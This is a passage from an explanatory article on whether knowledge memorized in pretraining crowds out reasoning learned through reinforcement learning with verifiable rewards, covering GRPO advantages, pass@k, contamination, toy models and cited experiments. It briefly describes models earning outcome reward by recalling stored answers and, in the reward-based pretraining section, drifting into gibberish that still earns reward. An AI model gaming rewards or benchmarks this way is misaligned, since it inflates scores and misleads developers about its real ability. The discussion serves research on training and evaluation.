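# Does memorized pretraining knowledge crowd out the reasoning that reinforcement learning is meant to teach?

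## How pretraining stores answers and how reinforcement learning rewards them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns from trillions of tokens of existing text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of the recent progress on mathematics and programming has come from one post-training method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Pretraining text may already contain these problems, sometimes with full solutions, and a model that reproduces a solution from that text earns the same reward as a model that works it out. The worry is that memorized knowledge may therefore crowd out the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning was supposed to produce.

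### The stages of training

Pretraining has one objective, which is to predict the next token in a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights, the network's numerical parameters, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, write this as minimizing the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to text y after prompt x. They point out that the next two stages use the same formula on different data.

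One of these is mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data such as worked mathematics and code. The term has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). They use it for training that mixes the selected data with general text, as opposed to switching completely to specialized material. The other stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions.

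*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data. The models went through general pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion tokens, and a further stage for handling long documents. They then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

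A base model is a model after pretraining and before any later training. Pretraining includes mid-training, so a base model may have been trained on more than raw web text. The mid-training data for Olmo 3 deliberately included instructions and written-out chains of thought, to prepare the model for later training. Most other developers of downloadable models do not disclose their data, and Ettinger and colleagues complain that researchers therefore cannot distinguish what reinforcement learning added from what was already in the base model.

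### What pretraining leaves in the weights

Predicting the next token well requires different things of different texts, and the weights end up holding at least three kinds of content.

Some of what pretraining stores is verbatim text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took 100-token passages from 200 books, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is tiny for text the model has not memorized. Even if every token had a 90% chance, the model would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the 14 models they tested had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that the researchers could generate nearly the entire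 book from its first few words. Exact matching also undercounts memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing word for word, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. In the same study, larger models had more extractable text.

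Facts and procedures are harder to locate, because a model can express them in many wordings. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their estimated influence on a model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. They used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how much a model's output would change if a given training document had counted for more or less. They repeated the ranking for each of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

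For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when the answer occurred elsewhere in the sample. The models relied instead on documents that showed how to do the calculation, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. This is fairly direct evidence that pretraining stores methods as well as answers. But the tasks were easy (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations), and the researchers chose them because the models already solved them reliably. The finding may not carry over to competition mathematics, where worked solutions to famous problems circulate widely.

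### Why a correct answer does not settle how the model found it

Here, recall means producing an answer or a whole solution stored in the weights from training text. Reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that also work on problems the model has not seen, and it can draw on any amount of stored knowledge.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) places a third category, comprehension, between memorization and reasoning. The paper defines memorization as near-exact reproduction, which fails once the wording changes much. It defines comprehension as learned associations that survive paraphrase, and reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the problem. Comprehension can fall on either side of the simpler two-way division, depending on whether the association supplies a stored answer or a usable step.

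One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The condition holds exactly when n divides 24. The number 24 has eight divisors, and excluding 1 leaves 7. A model that prints "7" may have counted divisors or reproduced a solution from a web page, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, only the first 40% of this problem, which breaks off before the number 2²⁴ appears. The model supplied the missing words, including the number, then gave a full solution with the answer 7. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same fragment, continued with a different question about divisors. So Qwen had memorized the problem. Its output also included a complete and correct chain of steps, so visible working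 doesn't prove reasoning either, since a model can recall the working along with the answer.

Changing the numbers can test whether a model has only memorized the solution. With 2³⁶ in place of 2²⁴, the same method gives 8, since 36 has nine divisors. A model that counts divisors will get this right, but one that has only memorized the old solution will probably still answer 7.

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 100 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, using scripts to change variable names and constants. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered versions. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) later rewrote all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Accuracy fell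 for all 18 models tested, but only a little when the variables were renamed and much more when the setting and the answer changed while the plan of the proof stayed the same.

Such drops suggest recall, but they do not measure it cleanly. In one of Hao and colleagues' example problems, the original answer is a simple ratio, (2/5)√5, while the rewritten version leads to a cubic equation with a root near 1.552. A model might fail the new version because it relied on a stored solution, or because the algebra got harder. In 63 of the 100 Putnam-AXIOM variations, only the variable names changed, so a stored final answer would still have been correct.

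Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, and it can make a high benchmark score overstate a model's ability. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish it from a milder condition, in which the training data contain huge numbers of similar problems but not the test items. A model trained on 10,000 school word problems may need little more than pattern completion to solve the next one, whereas a model trained on only three would have to reason.

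### How reinforcement learning turns answers into updates

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems with known answers. The model writes a solution, and a program returns a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

The method became prominent with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, without SFT first. DeepSeek gave equal weight to two rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the working and the final answer inside the right tags. It did not otherwise constrain how the model reached its answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

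The algorithm behind this result was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model samples a group of answers, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

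The advantage measures how much better an answer scored than the average of its group. Training then makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so a muddled step in a solution that happens to reach the correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that led to that answer. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step separately, but this needs a second model trained to judge steps.

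Suppose three of the group's eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or −0.77. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.) If two of the correct answers came from recall and one from reasoning, all three would still get +1.29, because the formula uses only the rewards.

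Now suppose that all eight answers are correct. The mean is 1 and every reward equals it, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, although other problems in the same batch still contribute. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong.

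| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

The rows for one and seven correct answers show that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, where the standard deviation is small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes this side effect. A lone success among seven failures gets an advantage about twice as large as a success in the group with three. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of problems on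 which every sampled answer was correct kept growing during training.

To keep training stable, GRPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in one update. *DAPO* shows that this restricts increases for unlikely tokens much more than for likely ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, whereas the limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore has little effect on increases for memorized text, which consists mostly of likely tokens, but a new line of reasoning may well depend on a few unlikely tokens whose probabilities can rise only slowly.

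### Counting successes over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt is often a poor guide to what a model can do, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard way of estimating it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). One draws n answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes

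pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. For the group above, with eight answers and three correct, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93. Plugging the single-attempt accuracy into 1 − (1 − 0.375)⁴ would give 0.85, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut comes out too low on average.

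Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps to separate two effects of training. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at a large k does not change, the model has probably become more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes. If pass@k rises too, the model may be solving problems it could not solve before. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a base model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling on what it can do without further training. This ceiling is rough because sixteen guesses will often include the right answer when a problem has only a few possible answers, and a model that recalls a solution only occasionally will also score well at large k.

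### The question and the three main views

Views differ on whether knowledge memorized in pretraining crowds out the reasoning that reinforcement learning is meant to teach. One view is that recall displaces reasoning, because a model that can already produce the stored answer is under little pressure to learn a method. This view combines separate claims about reward, practice, capacity and the order of learning. Another is that reasoning is built from pretrained knowledge, so a model with less knowledge would reason worse. A third is that reinforcement learning only makes the base model use some of its existing abilities more often and others less often, and teaches no new reasoning that recall could crowd out.

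## The case that recalled answers displace reasoning

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, argued for the first of these views in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things. The network picks up knowledge, and it also develops internal procedures for solving problems by learning the patterns in internet text. He thinks only the procedures are worth having. The knowledge is "probably holding back the neural networks", in his view, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task departs from what the internet contains. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core", a model that has the problem-solving strategies and looks facts up.

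Karpathy's example was nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone he had just written. He had used his own routine to coordinate training across several processors instead of the standard software component, but the coding models he tried kept pushing him back to the standard one. He attributed this to "too much memory" of how people usually do things.

Later in the interview Patel observed that children learn well but forget almost everything from their first years. Karpathy agreed that poor memory helps. A language model can recite a random string after one or two passes of training, which no person could do. He thinks people find general patterns partly because they can't memorize the details. He also blamed memorization for the size of current models. Most internet text is junk, he said, so compressing it is "memory work instead of cognitive work". He thought a good core might need only a billion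 parameters.

These are an experienced engineer's intuitions, and Karpathy offered no experiment to support them. He also qualified them by saying that a model needs some basic knowledge, because if it looks everything up "you can't think in your head". He recalled an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to operate web pages from rewards alone. Rewards came too rarely for the agents to learn anything, and in his view the agents lacked the representations that pretraining on text now supplies. So even on his account, the cognitive core comes from pretraining.

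### Tests in unfamiliar programming languages

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, similarly hypothesize that models reason poorly in new settings because their reasoning is tied to the knowledge they learned it with. They tested this by choosing tasks that models do easily in Python and asking models to do them in two obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which operate on a strip of memory cells. Befunge programs run along paths on a two-dimensional grid. Every prompt included the language's full rules and worked examples, so in principle a model could solve the task without having seen the language before.

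The six models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. When asked to write a Brainfuck program to sort five items, OpenAI's o1 scored 1% and the other five scored zero. In Befunge, with ten examples in the prompt, the models' programs printed two-letter words correctly 72% to 100% of the time, but the models almost never wrote a working program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

o1 was the exception in Brainfuck, printing two-letter words 64% to 71% of the time, while no other model exceeded 13%. OpenAI had trained o1 extensively with reinforcement learning, and Han and colleagues think this probably explains the difference. If so, the result fits poorly with their thesis, because o1 had also gone through ordinary pretraining and its stored knowledge had not prevented reinforcement learning from helping.

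The low scores may mean that the models' reasoning was tied to Python, or that the models knew too little Brainfuck and needed more knowledge. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a larger test, favors the second explanation. The best models solved all 80 of its problems in Python but at most 11% in any of five obscure languages, and three worked examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models were limited by their unfamiliarity with the languages.

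A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace where they could edit files and run code. With these tools, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems, up from 2.5% from the prompt alone, and averaged 99.7% over four of the languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge, it usually wrote a Python program that generated the required code. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79. So most of its success came from using a language it knew well to write code in one it did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stored knowledge mainly gets in the way. The results also make the 2025 scores a poor guide to what current models can do with tools.

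### Reward-based pretraining

Han and colleagues' more basic claim is that the order of training matters. A network trained only to predict the next token can do well by exploiting surface regularities, without learning the procedure that produced the text. They suspect this leaves the model in a "local minimum", a way of working that no small change improves, and that later reinforcement learning cannot get the model out because it searches for improvements close to what the model already does.

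Han and colleagues therefore propose reward-based pretraining, in which reinforcement learning comes first. Training would begin with artificial tasks or games that use few symbols, because trying random sequences from a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens would almost never produce a correct solution. The tasks would get harder over time. Developers would then keep the network's middle layers and adapt its input and output layers to natural language. Han and colleagues would also separate memory from computation, with an external store for knowledge and a reasoning network that reads only a little text at a time.

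Han and colleagues tested the idea on substitutes for a language model, starting with the game of Go on a 9×9 board. One program learned from rewards alone. Another first imitated 100 top players and then learned from rewards, with a penalty that kept it close to its imitation of humans. The reward-only program won 66% of games against the other, and 92% when the penalty was stronger. This is evidence against the penalty more than against prior knowledge. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could reach the same strategy, but they argue that language models need some such penalty because otherwise they drift into gibberish that still earns reward.

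Their second experiment used Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained language model, on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are perpendicular to a given one. The base model scored 89% on test questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on questions paired with bare answers and then applied reinforcement learning, it scored 100% on the training questions and 80% on the test questions. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer immediately, so it wrote no intermediate steps for reinforcement learning to reward.

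This result is the better evidence for their view, because it shows memorized answers blocking later learning through a visible mechanism. It doesn't show that pretraining has the same effect. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the one that did better had all of that model's knowledge too. The other did worse because it had been trained narrowly on answers without working, for the same task that the rewards were meant to teach.

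### Sutskever's two students

People sometimes group Karpathy's remarks with an analogy that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in his November 2025 conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In it, one student practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing every technique, while another practices for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career and says current models resemble the first, only more so.

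Sutskever's analogy is about too much narrow practice in reinforcement learning. He had just suggested that companies design their training tasks with target benchmarks in mind, then collect every competition problem and generate more. When Patel suggested that pretraining might amount to the 10,000 hours, Sutskever said he didn't think pretraining had a human analog. He did say that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", which is closer to Karpathy's point. But he treats poor generalization as the basic problem and does not blame stored knowledge for it. His comparison therefore gives little support to the view that stored knowledge displaces reasoning. If anything, it suggests that reinforcement learning can produce shallow skill on its own.

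### Four claims that can come apart

"Crowding out" can mean at least four things, and someone can accept one of them and reject the others.

- The reward claim is that outcome rewards strengthen recall whenever recall earns more reward than reasoning.
- The practice claim is that problems a model already solves by recall give no signal for improving its reasoning.
- The capacity claim is that stored facts take up parameters or circuits that reasoning could use.
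- The order claim is that what a model memorizes first makes the general rule harder to learn later.

Karpathy makes the capacity claim in his remarks about "memory work" and a billion-parameter core, and Han and colleagues make the order claim when they describe a local minimum. Neither source spells out the reward claim, though others have. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that even rewards unrelated to correctness activate stored answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that guess an answer and then check it, and conjectures that outcome rewards encourage this because "nothing in the objective distinguishes a derived success from a searched one". Outcome rewards also don't distinguish a derived answer from a recalled one.

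### When rewards favor recall

A toy model with invented numbers shows when the reward claim should hold. On each attempt, a language model recalls with probability p and reasons otherwise. Recall succeeds with chance a on a fraction c of the training problems, the ones it has memorized, and never on the rest. Reasoning succeeds with chance b on all of them. Suppose first that a single parameter θ sets the choice for every problem, with p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a higher θ means more recall. The expected reward is

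J = p·c·a + (1 − p)·b

and since the derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), the gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(ca − b).

Recall grows only if c exceeds b/a. The starting value of p affects how fast recall changes but not whether it grows or shrinks.

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the threshold is one third. For a model that starts with p = 0.2 and has memorized half the problems (c = 0.5), the gradient is 0.16 × (0.45 − 0.30) = +0.024, so recall grows. If the model has memorized a fifth of them (c = 0.2), the gradient is 0.16 × (0.18 − 0.30) = −0.019, so reasoning grows.

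If recall takes over, the reward curve would still look healthy because training accuracy rises from 33% to 45%. However, accuracy on problems the model has not memorized falls from 24% to zero.

The contamination threshold can be far below one third when problems are hard. If reasoning succeeds only 5% of the time, memorizing about 6% of the problems is enough to push training toward recall. The threshold also changes as the model learns. With c = 0.5, training favors reasoning if its success rate rises above 45% before recall has become dominant.

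The conflict between recall and reasoning depends mostly on the assumption that one parameter governs every problem. Suppose instead that the model can choose between them separately for memorized and fresh problems. On a memorized problem the gradient is p(1 − p)(a − b), or +0.096 at the starting point, so recall grows. On a fresh problem it is −p(1 − p)b, or −0.048, so reasoning grows. The conflict largely disappears, and the model becomes more accurate on both kinds of problem.

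| How the model chooses | Share memorized | What grows | Training accuracy, start → end | Accuracy on fresh problems, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice for all problems | 0.5 | recall | 33% → 45% | 24% → 0% |
| One choice for all problems | 0.2 | reasoning | 28% → 30% | 24% → 30% |
| Separate choices | 0.5 | recall on memorized problems, reasoning on fresh ones | 33% → 60% | 24% → 30% |

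Real models probably fall somewhere in between. The Qwen model that Wu and colleagues studied could supply the missing part of a competition problem, so it had plenty of information about which problems were familiar. But a model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one can change its behavior on another. The harm predicted by the reward claim depends mostly on how far the habit of recalling spreads from memorized problems to new ones, which is an empirical question.

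The formula above describes the simplest training algorithm, REINFORCE. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE maximizes the average success rate, while GRPO with very large groups in effect divides each problem's gradient by √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current chance of success on that problem. Problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves therefore count for more, which can shift the threshold. In the example with a single choice, the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.37 when p is 0.2, and to 0.47 when p is 0.8, because success on fresh problems is rare and each success counts for more. With groups of eight answers, the threshold stays near 0.36, since many groups contain no success on a fresh problem and contribute nothing. Other values of a and b can lower the threshold slightly.

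Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a more general model of the same kind, in which a language model first picks one of several solution patterns, each with a fixed success rate. They prove that for a given question, training moves toward the pattern with the highest success rate. They also show that this can be very slow if the best pattern starts out rare and a second-best pattern beats the model's current average. Their patterns were styles of working, such as checking each step, but the argument would also apply to recall. Recall with a mediocre success rate could delay a better method for a long time if most of the model's other attempts fail.

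Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO on average favors correct chains of thought, provided that correct chains lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do. This seems to be evidence against the claim that recall displaces reasoning, but recall makes the condition less likely to hold, because a model can write faulty working and then give the right answer from memory.

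Suppose that in the toy model recall always comes with a flawed chain, and that reasoning reaches the right answer exactly when its chain is correct. On a memorized problem with p = 0.2, flawed chains end in a right answer 24% of the time. With p = 0.9 the figure is 84%, and most of a correct chain's advantage is gone. The theorem holds in both cases, but recall still gains on reasoning overall because most attempts at reasoning fail, so the theorem and the reward claim are compatible.

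To refute the reward claim, researchers would need to know which problems a model has memorized and train it on a set where recall earns more reward than reasoning. If training did not increase the model's use of recall, the claim would be false. The model's accuracy on versions of the problems with changed numbers would help distinguish recall from reasoning.

### What happens to practice

The toy model has so far held b, the success rate of reasoning, fixed. If training can also improve b, the gradient for b has a factor of 1 − p, because reasoning improves only from attempts that use it. At p = 0.2 the model gets 80% of the possible practice, and at p = 0.9 it gets 10%.

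This loss remains even if the model can choose separately for memorized and fresh problems. Once it recalls the answer to every memorized problem and reasons through every fresh one, it practices reasoning on only a share 1 − c of the training set, which is half the problems in the example. GRPO can also waste some attempts at reasoning, because a correct answer that the model worked out gets an advantage of zero if recall makes every other answer in its group correct.

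The reward claim therefore implies more damage than the practice claim. If the reward claim is right, training can make a model worse at unfamiliar problems than it was before. If only the practice claim is right, the memorized problems waste computing time, and a developer could compensate by adding fresh ones.

Researchers could test the practice claim by training one copy of a model only on problems whose answers it recalls almost every time, and another copy on the same number of equally difficult fresh problems. If both copies improved equally on new problems, the claim would be wrong. Improvement in the first copy would not by itself settle the question, since a model can also gain from learning to present its answers in the required format.

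### Testing capacity and order

The toy model provides no evidence about the capacity claim, because its routes do not compete for space. A test would need two networks of the same size with the same training in reasoning, only one of which also had to memorize many unrelated facts. That network would have to be close to its storage limit, because with room to spare it would reason as well as the other whether or not facts and reasoning compete. If the two still reasoned equally well near that limit, stored facts would not be displacing reasoning at that size.

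Testing the claim about order requires changing the sequence of training while keeping the total the same. One model would memorize particular cases first and then train on material that teaches the rule, while another would train on the same material in reverse order or mixed together. The claim fails if the model that memorized first needs no more training on the rule than the other to reach the same accuracy on unseen cases. Han and colleagues' vector experiment doesn't meet this standard because one model received more fine-tuning than the other.

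## The case that reasoning is built from pretrained knowledge

The opposing view is that reasoning is built from stored knowledge. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model already writes at least occasionally. What the model writes when reinforcement learning begins depends on its earlier training, mostly pretraining.

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 samples has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%, so almost every group gives advantages of zero. Practice on easier problems can improve these odds, but the model has to solve some of those first. The OpenAI web agents that Karpathy recalled had this problem.

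### Coverage and prediction loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put the argument in mathematical form. Coverage is how much probability a model already gives to correct full solutions. They measure it by comparing the model's distribution over responses, π̂, with a reference distribution π, which stands for the text the model learned from:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ], with the response y drawn from π

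This is the share of reference responses to which the model assigns at most 1/N of their reference probability, so a low value means good coverage. If the reference distribution gives a proof a probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.001%, the ratio is 10,000, and the proof counts as missing for every N up to 10,000.

They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, in which a model draws N answers and a checker keeps the best one. For reinforcement learning, they report only that researchers think methods like GRPO need some form of coverage.

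A model can predict text well and still have poor coverage, because prediction loss is an average and coverage depends on the worst cases. The part of the loss that better training could remove is the average, over reference responses, of the logarithm of the ratio above. Coverage depends on how often that logarithm exceeds log N.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A assigns every reference response a probability that is too low by a factor of about 2.7, so its avoidable loss is 1. Model B assigns the correct probability to 95% of the responses, but its probabilities for the other 5% are too low by a factor of a million. Its avoidable loss is 0.05 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.69. Model B is the better predictor, but at N = 100 it misses 5% of the responses, while model A misses none. If that 5% consists of long proofs, model B is the worse starting point for learning to write proofs.

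Chen and colleagues similarly found that when they trained models on a graph reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as the avoidable loss kept falling. The loss also grew with solution length, since errors add up over tokens, whereas coverage at the end of training did not depend on length. Their main theorem is more encouraging for pretraining because it shows that learning to predict the next token improves coverage faster than the loss would suggest. However, the theorem is only useful for a task if the training text contains good solutions to it with reasonable probability.

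The theory supports the claim that reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, but it does not show that the useful part of pretraining is reasoning. A model that has memorized the solution to a problem has excellent coverage of that problem, and reinforcement learning will readily strengthen the memorized solution. The coverage argument is therefore compatible with the reward claim.

### Knowing the parts of a solution

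Coverage concerns whole solutions, but a model can know every part of a solution without ever writing the whole. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit while dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each operation is an atomic skill, a single step used to build longer solutions.

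Qu taught three small models both operations separately until they performed each almost perfectly. None of the models solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the operations, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu gave other copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems, and trained all of them with GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

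| Model | Separate operations only | Plus 100 mixed examples | Plus 300 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Two of the three models learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen some mixed examples. Gemma, the third, learned without them, and Qu later found in its logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few solutions were apparently enough. These are toy tasks, and other experiments have been more successful at getting reinforcement learning to combine known skills. But they show that for reinforcement learning to work, the model's knowledge has to be in a form that sometimes produces a complete solution.

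Qu also points out that a model may solve whole problems while failing tests of the skills those problems seem to require. The researcher may have broken the problems down wrongly, or the model may be relying on memorized examples. High coverage with weak atomic skills is therefore a reason to check for memorization.

### How much pretraining is enough

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens and ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) directly on copies saved along the way. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning.

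Four billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the general pretraining that Olmo 3 received. So a model can learn something from rewards without first being trained on most of the internet, which gives some support to Han and colleagues' wish to start reinforcement learning early. But the text was unusually rich. About a fifth of it was mathematics, or about 800 million tokens by that stage if the mix was even.

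The early result is also fragile, because some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues reported the ones that worked. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token copy, the training rewards were nearly the same as in a successful run, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Memorizing the training problems would produce this pattern, although Bansal and colleagues did not establish the cause. Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain the successful runs, since the model already had eight worked examples in its prompt when it scored 2%.

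On MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, reinforcement learning alone helped less and scored below SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model four times as large on the same text, and another of the original size with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics. The larger model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but improved no more than the original had. The model with the extra mathematics improved substantially more, and reinforcement learning alone now matched SFT.

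This is good evidence that a model's pretraining text can matter more than its size for how much it gains from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the extra text included over a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The model might have learned general methods from them, or solution templates that fit the test unusually well. This is the milder condition that Nwadike and colleagues distinguished from contamination.

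### Problems built to order

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reduced this ambiguity by generating all the training text themselves. Each problem is a network of quantities linked by arithmetic, which a program turns into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The number of operations sets the difficulty. They removed exact duplicates across the training and test sets, and they counted a test answer as correct only if every step and the final result were right, so a model could not score by recalling a final number.

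Their main model had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. The effects of reinforcement learning on this model matched what the coverage argument predicts. Training on problems in the same range made the model more consistent but did not raise its pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. On problems with 17 to 20 operations, the model almost never succeeded, and its rewards stagnated.

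Another experiment tested how much pretraining knowledge reinforcement learning needs. The pretraining data included zoo problems of every depth, but any school problems in it were the simplest kind, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from both settings at all depths. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve deeper ones. At 1% it did, even those with 20 operations, apparently by carrying over what it had learned from zoo problems. The threshold depends on the examples, though. In a related test, where the school problems in pretraining covered all depths, 0.1% was enough even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

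Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of pretraining problems with roughly seven to ten operations, near the top of the original range, and kept the reinforcement learning problems fixed at 11 to 14 operations. When the seven-to-ten-operation problems made up 20% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when they made up a much larger share.

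### Whether the shrinking gain is crowding out

Models with more exposure to the harder problems scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, although those with the most exposure gained the least from the training. The smaller gain therefore does not by itself show that prior knowledge displaces reasoning.

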